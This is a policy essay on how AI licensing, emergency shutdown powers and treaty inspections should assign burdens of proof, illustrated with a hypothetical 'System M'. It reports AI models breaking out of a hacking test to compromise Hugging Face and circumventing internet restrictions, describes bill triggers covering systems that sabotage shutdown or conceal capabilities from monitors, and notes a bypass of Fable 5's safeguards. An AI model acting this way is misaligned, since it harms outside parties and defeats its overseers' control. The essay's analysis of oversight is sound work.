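Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is weak in all three needs no permission. If it is strong in two, its developer must register the training and, before release, provide independent audits and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. Deployment then requires a stricter safety case and features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove. A system that exceeds 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 operations per second in use, is prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap. A developer cannot argue that its model is an exception to this cap, as it can under the EU's presumption.

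The developer and the regulator could disagree about System M's tier. Aguirre rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong in intelligence but not in generality, and GPT-4 as the reverse. The developer would compare System M to AlphaFold and say that it specialises in code. A regulator who suspected that it could do much more would put it in the tier that requires approval before training.

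Aguirre also wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems, so that victims could recover damages without proving that the developer was careless. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, with a safety case that an agency or accredited auditor has approved. It could also avoid it by showing that its compute was no more than a tenth of the caps, which would require only credible estimates. System M would qualify for this second exemption if the compute count stopped at generating the data. But under Aguirre's definition the total is 1.32 × 10^26, which is above the highest threshold he allows, so the developer would need a safety case.

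The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, would require two permissions once its pause ended. A company would need a charter from the new department, and Cappelletti reports that advanced systems would also need federal approval before deployment. Like a bank charter, this one would cover the company, so a chartered company could presumably still be refused approval for a particular model. Both requirements would apply from 10^25 operations. System M would need neither permission if only its final run counted, but both if generating its data also counted.

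Sanders and Casar's summary makes the new regulator responsible for establishing "clear rules and model review processes" before the pause ends. If those rules also settled what an applicant must prove, then under the same statute one administration could require a routine check of compute records and another a safety test that no applicant could pass. A capability report that revealed one of the bill's forbidden precursor traits could also be used to prosecute the applicant, and American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The law could make honest testing safer for developers by protecting results that they disclose promptly.

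S. 2938 would require developers to provide evidence about their systems, but not to convince anyone that the systems are safe. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned parameters). Anyone who did not comply, or who released a system before complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to AGORA's copy of the bill. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model proved alarmingly good at hacking would receive a formal report on the risks and could then lawfully release the model.

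The bill is therefore weak as a licence but good for gathering evidence. In a plan for a permanent framework, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend licensing requirements based on the test results. In the meantime, however, dangerous models could go on sale.

Dean Ball nonetheless called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials couldn't refuse a model for its test results, but they would decide what to ask for, and the developer couldn't release the model until it had complied. A hostile secretary could delay a release for months by making one request after another. A deadline for requests would remove much of that power. The latest action listed in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

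### Drugs and reactors

American drug companies have a much heavier burden. Since 1962 they have had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug works, as well as show that it is safe for its intended use. If the studies leave either point open, the FDA must refuse approval. To start a trial, a company only has to file its plan and wait 30 days, unless the agency orders a hold. An AI law could copy this pattern, with a light check before training and a demanding one before release. However, an early drug trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, whereas a model with dangerous abilities might do damage from inside the developer's network as soon as it exists.

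Reactor licensing looks more like the licence tier. The applicant must persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of "reasonable assurance" that the public will be adequately protected, and much of its case consists of showing that the design meets specific limits. For example, long-standing rules require a calculation showing that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C) if the reactor lost its coolant. A local group that challenges part of an application must first produce some support for its objection, but the applicant then has to persuade the commission.

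The temperature limit on reactor fuel tubes is useful because engineers have spent decades heating the tubes in steam to see when they fail. Meeting the limit is therefore evidence of safety as well as compliance. Nobody has comparable evidence that models become unsafe somewhere between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 training operations.

| Regime | What the applicant must show | If the evidence is inconclusive |
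|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's tier for systems strong in all three properties | An adequate plan before training, and bounded risk before deployment | The developer may not proceed |
| S. 5493 | Whatever the new department's rules require | It depends on those rules |
| S. 2938 | That it has taken part and handed over what officials requested | The developer may release the system |
| US drug approval | That the drug is safe and effective | The company may not sell the drug |
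| US reactor licensing | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | The operator gets no licence |

### Does licensing concentrate power?

Many critics fear that licences would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Large companies can spread the cost of an application over more revenue, and they already employ the lawyers and testers needed. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, reported spending more than $500 million to prepare the application for its first design. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licences for powerful models to the US Senate in 2023, critics suspected him of trying to shut out rivals. Cappelletti reports that by September 2026, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk were all at odds with President Trump over calls for more government oversight. Executives who sincerely feared the technology would also ask for rules,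 so their support for oversight doesn't show that the critics are right.

The cost of applying for a licence matters most for runs near the threshold. The planned run for System M would take about 6.25 million chip-hours, or $12.5 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A $2 million application would add 16 per cent to that, but only 0.2 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar run. Supporters reply that a threshold exempts everyone below it and that an agency can waive fees, as the FDA does for a small company's first drug application. But Keep the Future Human concedes that a fixed limit will catch smaller and smaller clusters of chips as hardware improves.

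Supporters can also point out that a cap restrains the leaders most. Without one, a handful of companies can outspend everyone else, and their lead may grow. This is a good reply if the cap also covers existing models. If it covers only new training runs, a company that has already built a larger model owns something its competitors may not lawfully make. Aguirre's tiers deal with this by prohibiting the deployment of any model above the cap, but the pause that would begin his plan covers only new runs.

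Licences also give officials power, which they could use to reward political friends or punish critics. S. 2938 even directs the testing programme to develop options that include "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems likely. Written reasons, a right of appeal and limits that leave little to judgement would help. An official who checks a compute account has few ways to favour anyone, because another official with the same records and counting rule should reach the same total. Favouritism is harder to detect when officials judge a safety case, because two honest experts can disagree about it. A licence that tests only compliance is therefore less open to abuse than one that demands proof of safety, but it protects the public less if the limits are wrong.

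## The tripwire: showing danger in order to stop a system

The tripwire tier covers licensed systems that turn out to be dangerous and systems that never needed a licence. The regulator must act first, and a case would normally go through four stages.

1. Someone notices a possible sign of danger, such as a bad test result or a model that has switched off its own monitoring. Often only the developer can see it, so the law has to make the developer report it.
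2. The regulator shows enough to stop the system for a few days or weeks.
3. The regulator shows more, preferably to someone independent, to keep the system off.
4. Either the developer shows that the system is now safe enough to restart, or the regulator shows that it still isn't.

The difficulty of the second and third stages depends on how the legislature describes the sign of danger. The legislature can require the regulator to prove that the system is dangerous, or only that a specified event happened or that the system got a specified test score.

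### A positive test on System M

Suppose that, before anyone tests System M, there is a 5 per cent chance that it can break into well-defended networks. A test detects 80 per cent of the systems that have this ability and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that don't. System M tests positive. To see how likely it now is that System M has the ability, imagine 1,000 systems that each had the same 5 per cent chance before testing.

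1. Fifty of them are dangerous and 950 are safe.
2. The test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, which is 40.
3. It also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones, which is 95.
4. Of the 135 flagged systems, 40 are dangerous, so the chance that System M is dangerous is 40/135, or about 30 per cent.

The test has raised the chance that System M is dangerous sixfold, but the system is still probably harmless. A regulator that must prove System M is more likely than not to be dangerous therefore loses, and it falls even further short of the 75 per cent suggested earlier for a lasting stop. If the regulator only has to prove that System M failed a specified test, it can win by producing the test log.

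Across the 1,000 systems, the first design halts none on this test alone and leaves all 50 dangerous ones running. The second design halts 40 dangerous systems and 95 safe ones. With C and H as defined earlier, halting every flagged system is better than halting none if 40C is greater than 95H, that is, if letting a dangerous system run is more than about 2.4 times as bad as halting a safe one. A legislature that writes a test score into a statute decides in advance, for every system, how those two harms compare.

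A test score also spares the parties an argument about the starting chance, which affects the answer a lot.

| Chance of danger before testing | After one positive test | After two positive tests | After one negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 5.3% |

The developer would argue for the top row and the regulator for the bottom one. Neither would have much data to go on, since nobody has a large collection of similar models whose abilities are known for certain. In the middle row, a second positive test raises the probability of danger above 75 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If the first result was a false alarm caused by ordinary debugging, a second test built from similar tasks would probably produce the same error. A better test would help more than a second similar one. With a 5 per cent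 starting chance, one positive result proves danger on the balance of probabilities if the test wrongly flags fewer than about 4 per cent of safe systems.

A rule tied to a specific score or event can fail to cover danger that arises without it. Ten of the 50 dangerous systems pass the test, and a rule based only on the score would not stop them even if other evidence were alarming. Such a rule also gives developers a reason not to run the test.

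### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. The bill would make large AI companies keep the ability to suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill relies on a list of events and doesn't require the Secretary to find that a model is dangerous, although Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the targets as models that the government "deems too dangerous".

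The bill covers companies that offer an advanced system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power at cloud market prices. The Secretary would update both definitions every year. System M's training would cost about $14 million at the price assumed earlier, so the bill would not cover it. If the Secretary also counted the training of the larger model that wrote some of its data, the cost would be about $183 million, and coverage would depend on the developer's revenue.

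The Secretary can act after a "covered incident", which is any of the following outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
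- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission

Only the second of these requires harm. A coding agent that hid a single file edit from a monitor might meet the third. Some of the events would also be hard to prove. A regulator who alleged that a model had concealed an intention, for example, would first have to show that it had one. The damage trigger is easier to understand, but the regulator might have to wait for ten deaths and then prove that the system caused them.

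Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither has to agree. The Secretary must then determine that an incident "has occurred". The bill doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be, or require a finding that the danger continues. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so it might suspend one account or shut down the whole model. The company must preserve the weights and activity records, warn users, and confirm that it has obeyed. The Secretary must then check that it has.

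Another part of the bill uses a weaker standard, "evidence of a credible risk", for graduated measures such as slowing a system down. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to carry out these measures, but the weaker standard doesn't extend the power to issue emergency orders. Officials could not use that power even if they had excellent evidence that a model would cause a disaster next week, unless it had already done something on the list. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, therefore overstated the bill's reach in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) when he described it as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

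A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Judges usually ask whether an agency's findings were reasonable on the evidence, and don't decide the facts afresh, so the Secretary's view would carry a lot of weight. After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days.

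### Applying the Act to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was running the test with some safeguards switched off. The break-in appears to be the incident that Sanders's office cited in support of its ban on superintelligence.

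| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they decide that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
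| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI follows up new alerts, connects its models to the breach and stops the tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to this breach. But the version on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before the breach became public, and it is unclear whether it covers the breach. OpenAI could argue that everything happened during structured testing, which the bill excludes. The Secretary could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", whereas this environment was no longer controlled. The Secretary's reading better fits the exclusion's presumed purpose of letting companies provoke bad behaviour where it can't hurt anyone. However, the bill doesn't require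 "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment, so a court might side with OpenAI. Congress could fix this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

If the breach fell outside testing, the Secretary would probably rely on loss of control. OpenAI has conceded that the models' actions were unintended, but it could point out that the models were pursuing the goal it had given them, which was to solve the test. The Secretary would answer that breaking into another company was a separate goal, and that the models got around restrictions on their internet access. The damage trigger looks less promising, because the Secretary would have to attribute $100 million in losses to the breach.

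The bill would also have done little to stop the breach in time. Under it, companies must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, after it had shut the prototype down. If the 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the intrusion. But in June the agents' known activity was still inside OpenAI's research environment, where the testing exclusion is most likely to apply.

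### Benzene and the duty to show a significant risk

The leading American case on making a regulator prove danger concerns benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In the 1970s nobody knew whether low exposures were safe. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set limits as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

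The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Four of the nine justices held that OSHA first had to find that workplaces posed a "significant" risk, and that its policy wrongly left industry to prove that a safe level existed. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason, which was that Congress had given OSHA too little guidance.

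This burden is lighter than it sounds. OSHA had to prove a significant risk, but it did not need scientific certainty or have to wait for workers to die. A risk can be significant even if the harm is unlikely. Justice Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well call a one in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. Under the same wording, the regulator in System M's case could argue that a 30 per cent chance of a dangerous ability is itself a significant risk, even though it can't prove that System M is dangerous. It would then only need to convince the decision-maker that the calculation is sound.

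Even so, the burden caused a long delay. OSHA carried out the missing risk assessment and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, medical experts agreed in the 1980s that dust in cottonseed mills had some biological effect, but the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would substantially reduce. The experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly to measure the risk. An AI regulator that can't justify a halt could likewise order more tests and better logs, which cost the developer much less.

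### When a company cannot rule danger out

AI companies have sometimes adopted the opposite rule for themselves and acted because they could not show that a model was harmless. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block help with biological weapons. The company's rules required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do so, but that it could no longer rule this out because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests.

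The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed a release with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Stronger safeguards were therefore the default, and anyone in the company who wanted weaker ones had to justify them.

Ruling out danger can be a demanding standard. If System M's test had come back negative, the chance of danger would have fallen from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If "ruled out" means below 1 per cent, the developer would need a second, independent negative test, which would bring the chance down to about 0.3 per cent. So a single test isn't enough for a regulator to prove danger or for a developer to rule it out.

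A trigger that goes off so easily suits a response that causes little disruption. Anthropic kept selling Opus 4. The filters used some extra computing power and wrongly blocked some harmless requests, and the company could remove the safeguards if further testing showed the model didn't need them. Using the same trigger for a complete halt would stop many harmless systems.

Ruling danger out also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

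Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic no longer commits to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It promises to delay highly capable models, if necessary, when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument for their own models. It says it may also pause at other times, but doesn't promise to. It still promises that its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons will be at least as strong as those it gave Opus 4.

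Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That is a fair worry for a company acting alone, but a weaker reason for a legislature to drop a "cannot rule out" trigger, because a law can bind all the companies in a country at once.

### The interim halt

A tripwire law could require only reasonable suspicion to stop a system, then better evidence the longer the system stays off. The time limits below are only examples.

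| Step | What the regulator must show | Standard | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim halt, up to 14 days | Specific facts that point to the stated danger | Reasonable suspicion | The system keeps running |
| Extension, up to 90 days | A significant risk, and a plan of tests likely to settle the question | More likely than not | The halt ends |
| Lasting stop | The danger itself | Clear and convincing evidence | The halt ends |

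System M's positive test would justify the interim halt. It would probably justify the extension too, if the judge accepts that a 30 per cent chance is a significant risk. For the lasting stop, the regulator would need something like a second, independent positive test.

The requirement of specific facts matters at the first step because a law that used only a probability threshold could let the regulator halt every model similar to System M. With the invented costs used earlier, a short halt is worthwhile once the chance of danger is above about 5 per cent, and System M was already at 5 per cent before anyone tested it.

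American courts follow a similar sequence. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. To get a longer injunction before trial, the party must show, among other things, that it will probably win. Workplace law is stricter about emergencies. OSHA can skip the usual public consultation only if workers face a "grave danger", a higher standard than the significant risk it must show for an ordinary rule. In 1977 it issued an emergency limit on benzene after receiving a report that wrongly put exposures at two Ohio factories between zero and 15 parts per million. A court blocked the limit two days before it was due to take effect. The higher standard is easier to justify for OSHA because its emergency limits bind a whole industry for up to six months, whereas an interim halt would stop one system for two weeks.

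In June 2026 the US government in effect halted two AI systems without any such ladder. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

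The researchers' report would probably count as specific facts, so the government might well have met the first standard on the ladder. But export law set no deadline after that for officials to show more or lift the restriction. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

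Lieu and Moran also presented their bill as a response to this episode. But the bill's list of events does not cover a safeguard that researchers have learned to bypass, unless the model then does something on the list. Read literally, the bill might not cover either incident its sponsors cited.

### Who must prove what before a restart

Two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic's Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that, by its own account, stopped the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more legitimate coding work. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", SecurityBrief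 reported.

It is hard to tell who bore the burden of persuasion. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds like a licence that the company had to earn. But in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the controls based on the department's own evaluation of the risk. The evidence was good enough that the burden made no difference, but if it had been mixed, the outcome would have depended on who bore the burden, and no written rule settled that.

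If the regulator has the burden of proof, the halt ends on a fixed date unless the regulator proves that the system is still dangerous. This gives officials a reason to investigate quickly and stops them from turning a weak suspicion into a permanent ban. Showing that a system lacks an ability can take thousands of trials. If a regulator needed only reasonable suspicion to impose that task on a developer, it could move any system it disliked from the tripwire tier to something close to the ban tier. Meanwhile, hospitals or banks that relied on the system would have to manage without it.

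If the developer has the burden of proof, the system stays off until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem. The developer knows what it changed and can test the repair most cheaply. If the halt instead expired automatically, the developer would have a reason to stall. The US aviation regulator put the burden on Boeing after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software and officials had reviewed the changes.

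OpenAI's experience in July supports the same rule. After finding the compromised software service on 5 July, the company blocked the flaw it knew about and removed the passwords that agents had shared. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents got out through another flaw. A regulator who had to prove continuing danger on 7 July would have had little evidence, because OpenAI had already blocked the known flaw. A developer with the burden of proof would have had to explain why agents that had broken through one barrier wouldn't break through the next. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. It decides restarts case by case and doesn't automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests.

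For System M, the two rules give different results on the same evidence. After the positive test, the chance of danger is 30 per cent. If the regulator must show a 75 per cent chance of danger, the system restarts as soon as the interim halt expires. If the developer must show a 95 per cent chance of safety, one new negative test is not enough, because it leaves the chance of danger at 8.6 per cent. A second negative test would reduce it to 2 per cent, and the system could restart.

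A sensible compromise is to let the burden of proof depend on how much the regulator has proved. If the regulator halted the system on suspicion alone, the halt should lapse unless the regulator can prove more. If it has proved that a serious event took place, such as a break-in at another company, the developer should have to show that the cause is gone. A restart for a few vetted users could need less proof than a full one, since a mistake would usually do less damage.

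An emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for lifting one after the company has fixed the problem. A company that finished its repairs on day 61 would have missed the deadlines for both reconsideration and judicial review. It would have to persuade the Secretary to withdraw the order, without knowing what it had to show.

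## Proof between states

If System M's developer refuses to hand over its records, a court can order it to, and police can enter the building. Nobody can do that to a government that trains a forbidden system in a military data centre. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments have consented, and under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), disputes can go there only "by mutual consent". The suspected government also controls the site, so it can delay inspectors and remove evidence before they arrive.

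The accuser may be unwilling to show its best evidence if it comes from a spy or a hacked network, because revealing it could get the spy killed or let the suspect find and fix the vulnerability. But other governments have little reason to believe an accusation they can't check. The evidence is also likely to be weaker for AI than for nuclear tests. An underground nuclear explosion registers on seismometers thousands of kilometres away, whereas the 5,000 chips that trained System M might draw 7 megawatts, about as much as a factory.

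### Voting rules as burdens of proof

Arms treaties usually let a council of member governments decide whether a suspicion justifies an inspection. The council's voting rule works like a burden of proof because it determines what happens when members are unsure.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, favours the accuser. Under Article IX, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, meaning at least 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. If both have seats on the council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members vote against stopping it or abstain.

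The test-ban treaty favours the accused state. An inspection needs votes from at least 30 of the 51 council members, who must decide within 96 hours of the request. The accusing and accused governments may join the discussion but not vote. If both have seats, 49 members vote, and any 20 can prevent the inspection by withholding their support. The 30-vote threshold was a compromise between the United States, which wanted inspections to be easy to start, and China, which wanted them to be hard to start. Nobody has used the rule, because the treaty is not in force. Several of the 44 named states that must ratify it first, including the US and China, have not done so.

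Abstentions help the accused state under the test-ban treaty but help the accuser under the chemical convention. Suppose that 20 of 49 voting members want an inspection, 15 oppose it and 14 abstain because they can't decide. Under the test-ban rule, there is no inspection, because the accuser needs 30 votes. If the same council used the chemical convention's rule, the inspection would go ahead, because opponents would need 39 votes to stop it and would have only 15.

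| Agreement | If members can't agree | Votes needed to change that | Do the accuser and accused vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 to stop it | No |
| Test-ban treaty, at the start | There is no inspection | 30 of 51 to start it | No |
| Test-ban treaty, after the inspectors' progress report | The inspection continues | 26 of 51 to stop it | No |
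| MIRI draft | There is no inspection | Every council member to start it | Yes, if they are on the council |

A voting rule sets how many governments the accuser must persuade, but not how sure each of them must be. A member might vote for an inspection on a hunch, or against one despite excellent evidence because the accused is an ally. The treaties do set some requirements for the evidence. A request under the test-ban treaty must rest on data from its monitoring stations or on technical information that a government has gathered lawfully, for instance by satellite, so a defector's word alone would not be enough. The chemical convention has a looser requirement, that the request include "all appropriate information" behind the concern.

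Both treaties also require the inspected government to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance, which is close to a burden of production. The government may protect unrelated secrets, but if it restricts access to do so, the test-ban treaty requires it to try to show its compliance in some other way.

The chemical convention's rule looks better for AI if a needless inspection does much less harm than a missed violation. Weak evidence should then be enough to start an inspection, as with an interim halt. The main objection is that rivals would use inspections to look for commercial and military secrets. Penalties for abuse might discourage this, and the test-ban council could make a government that filed a frivolous request pay the costs or suspend its right to request inspections. But a light burden of proof doesn't guarantee that governments will request inspections.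 In the chemical convention's first 25 years, none requested a challenge inspection, although several publicly accused others of violations. An accuser might have had to reveal its sources, and an inspection that found nothing would have helped the suspect.

### Does precaution reverse the burden?

Argentina tried to use precaution to shift the burden of proof in a dispute over a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. It argued that the countries' 1975 river treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant environmental damage. It also argued that the treaty gave both sides an equal duty to persuade.

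In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty in dispute, but that this did not shift the burden to Uruguay. The court also held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, whichever side brought the case, though the accused state should cooperate by providing evidence it holds. Governments that want an AI developer's home state to prove safety should therefore say so in their treaty, because a general reference to precaution probably won't shift the burden.

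Argentina won part of the case. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its duty to cooperate with Argentina and the joint river commission while planning the mills, but not its duty to protect the environment. It is easier to prove that a government failed to notify its neighbour than that it polluted a river. Under an AI treaty, states might likewise catch more violations with a duty to report large training runs than with a rule against dangerous systems.

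Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, thought the court could not properly weigh such complex science without appointing its own experts. The same difficulty would arise if two governments submitted conflicting test results for an AI model. The governments also might not know how much evidence they needed. In a 2003 opinion cited in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained about the court's lack of guidance on this.

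### Iraq and the proof of absence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council reversed the burden of proof for one country, Iraq. It ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and give them up under inspection. An embargo on Iraqi oil would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. Any of the five permanent members could veto that agreement, so Iraq had to satisfy all five.

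In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, with no inspectors present and few reliable records. Until 1995, it also denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. When it later insisted that nothing was left, it lacked the documents to prove this and had no reputation for honesty. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for enforcing their AI treaty.

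Inspections resumed in November 2002. The following January, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that some 6,500 chemical bombs were unaccounted for, based on an Iraqi air force document. In February he warned the Council not to conclude that the missing chemical agent existed, though he could not rule it out. Iraq dug up fragments of old bombs and proposed tests of the soil where it had supposedly dumped its anthrax. Blix expected the results to remain open to interpretation, however good the technology.

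An American-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US set up to search for the weapons, found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

An example with invented numbers shows why the evidence available before the war could not settle whether Iraq still had weapons. Suppose there was an even chance that it did.

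1. Missing records are 90 per cent likely if Iraq is hiding weapons and 60 per cent likely if it destroyed them carelessly. Finding the records missing raises the chance of hidden weapons from 50 to 60 per cent, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.
2. Inspectors then visit 100 sites and find nothing. If weapons exist, each visit has an independent 2 per cent chance of finding them, so the chance of missing them every time is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent.
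3. The chance of hidden weapons falls to (0.6 × 0.13)/(0.6 × 0.13 + 0.4), or about 17 per cent.

Iraq would fail if it had to show a 95 per cent chance that it has disarmed, and its accusers would fall far short if they instead had to show that it more likely than not has weapons.

It was reasonable to put the burden of proof on Iraq after it had lied for years, but it was a mistake to treat its failure to prove that it had disarmed as proof that it was still armed. Secret evidence made the mistake worse. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council about mobile biological weapons laboratories. He relied heavily on an Iraqi defector whom other governments could not question, and who later admitted making the story up.

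A government can prove disarmament more easily if it keeps records and cooperates. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons without inspectors present, but it later gave inspectors detailed records and wide access, and they found no sign that it had kept any weapons. The MIRI draft avoids part of Iraq's problem by forbidding members to destroy AI chips without supervision. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. These rules would help a government account for its hardware, but they wouldn't help it prove that it had deleted a model, since a copy of the weights fits on a few disks.

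### A suspected violation under the MIRI draft

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the developer's side bears the burden of proof for declared training runs above 10^22 operations. Inspectors from the US and China, the first members of the Executive Council, must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse. If monitoring then finds worrying capabilities, the treaty's technical body can order an interim halt, although either council member can veto its decisions.

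The burden moves to the accuser when nobody has declared the run. Suppose the US suspects that China is training a copy of System M in an unregistered building. (The roles could just as well be reversed.)

1. Any member of the treaty may raise a concern. The US notifies China, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain.
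2. If the explanation doesn't resolve the matter, the US can ask the council for help. The council may have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions or, on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, propose a challenge inspection.
3. Every council member must agree to the inspection. China would then have 24 hours to let in a team that both governments had approved. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
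4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes.

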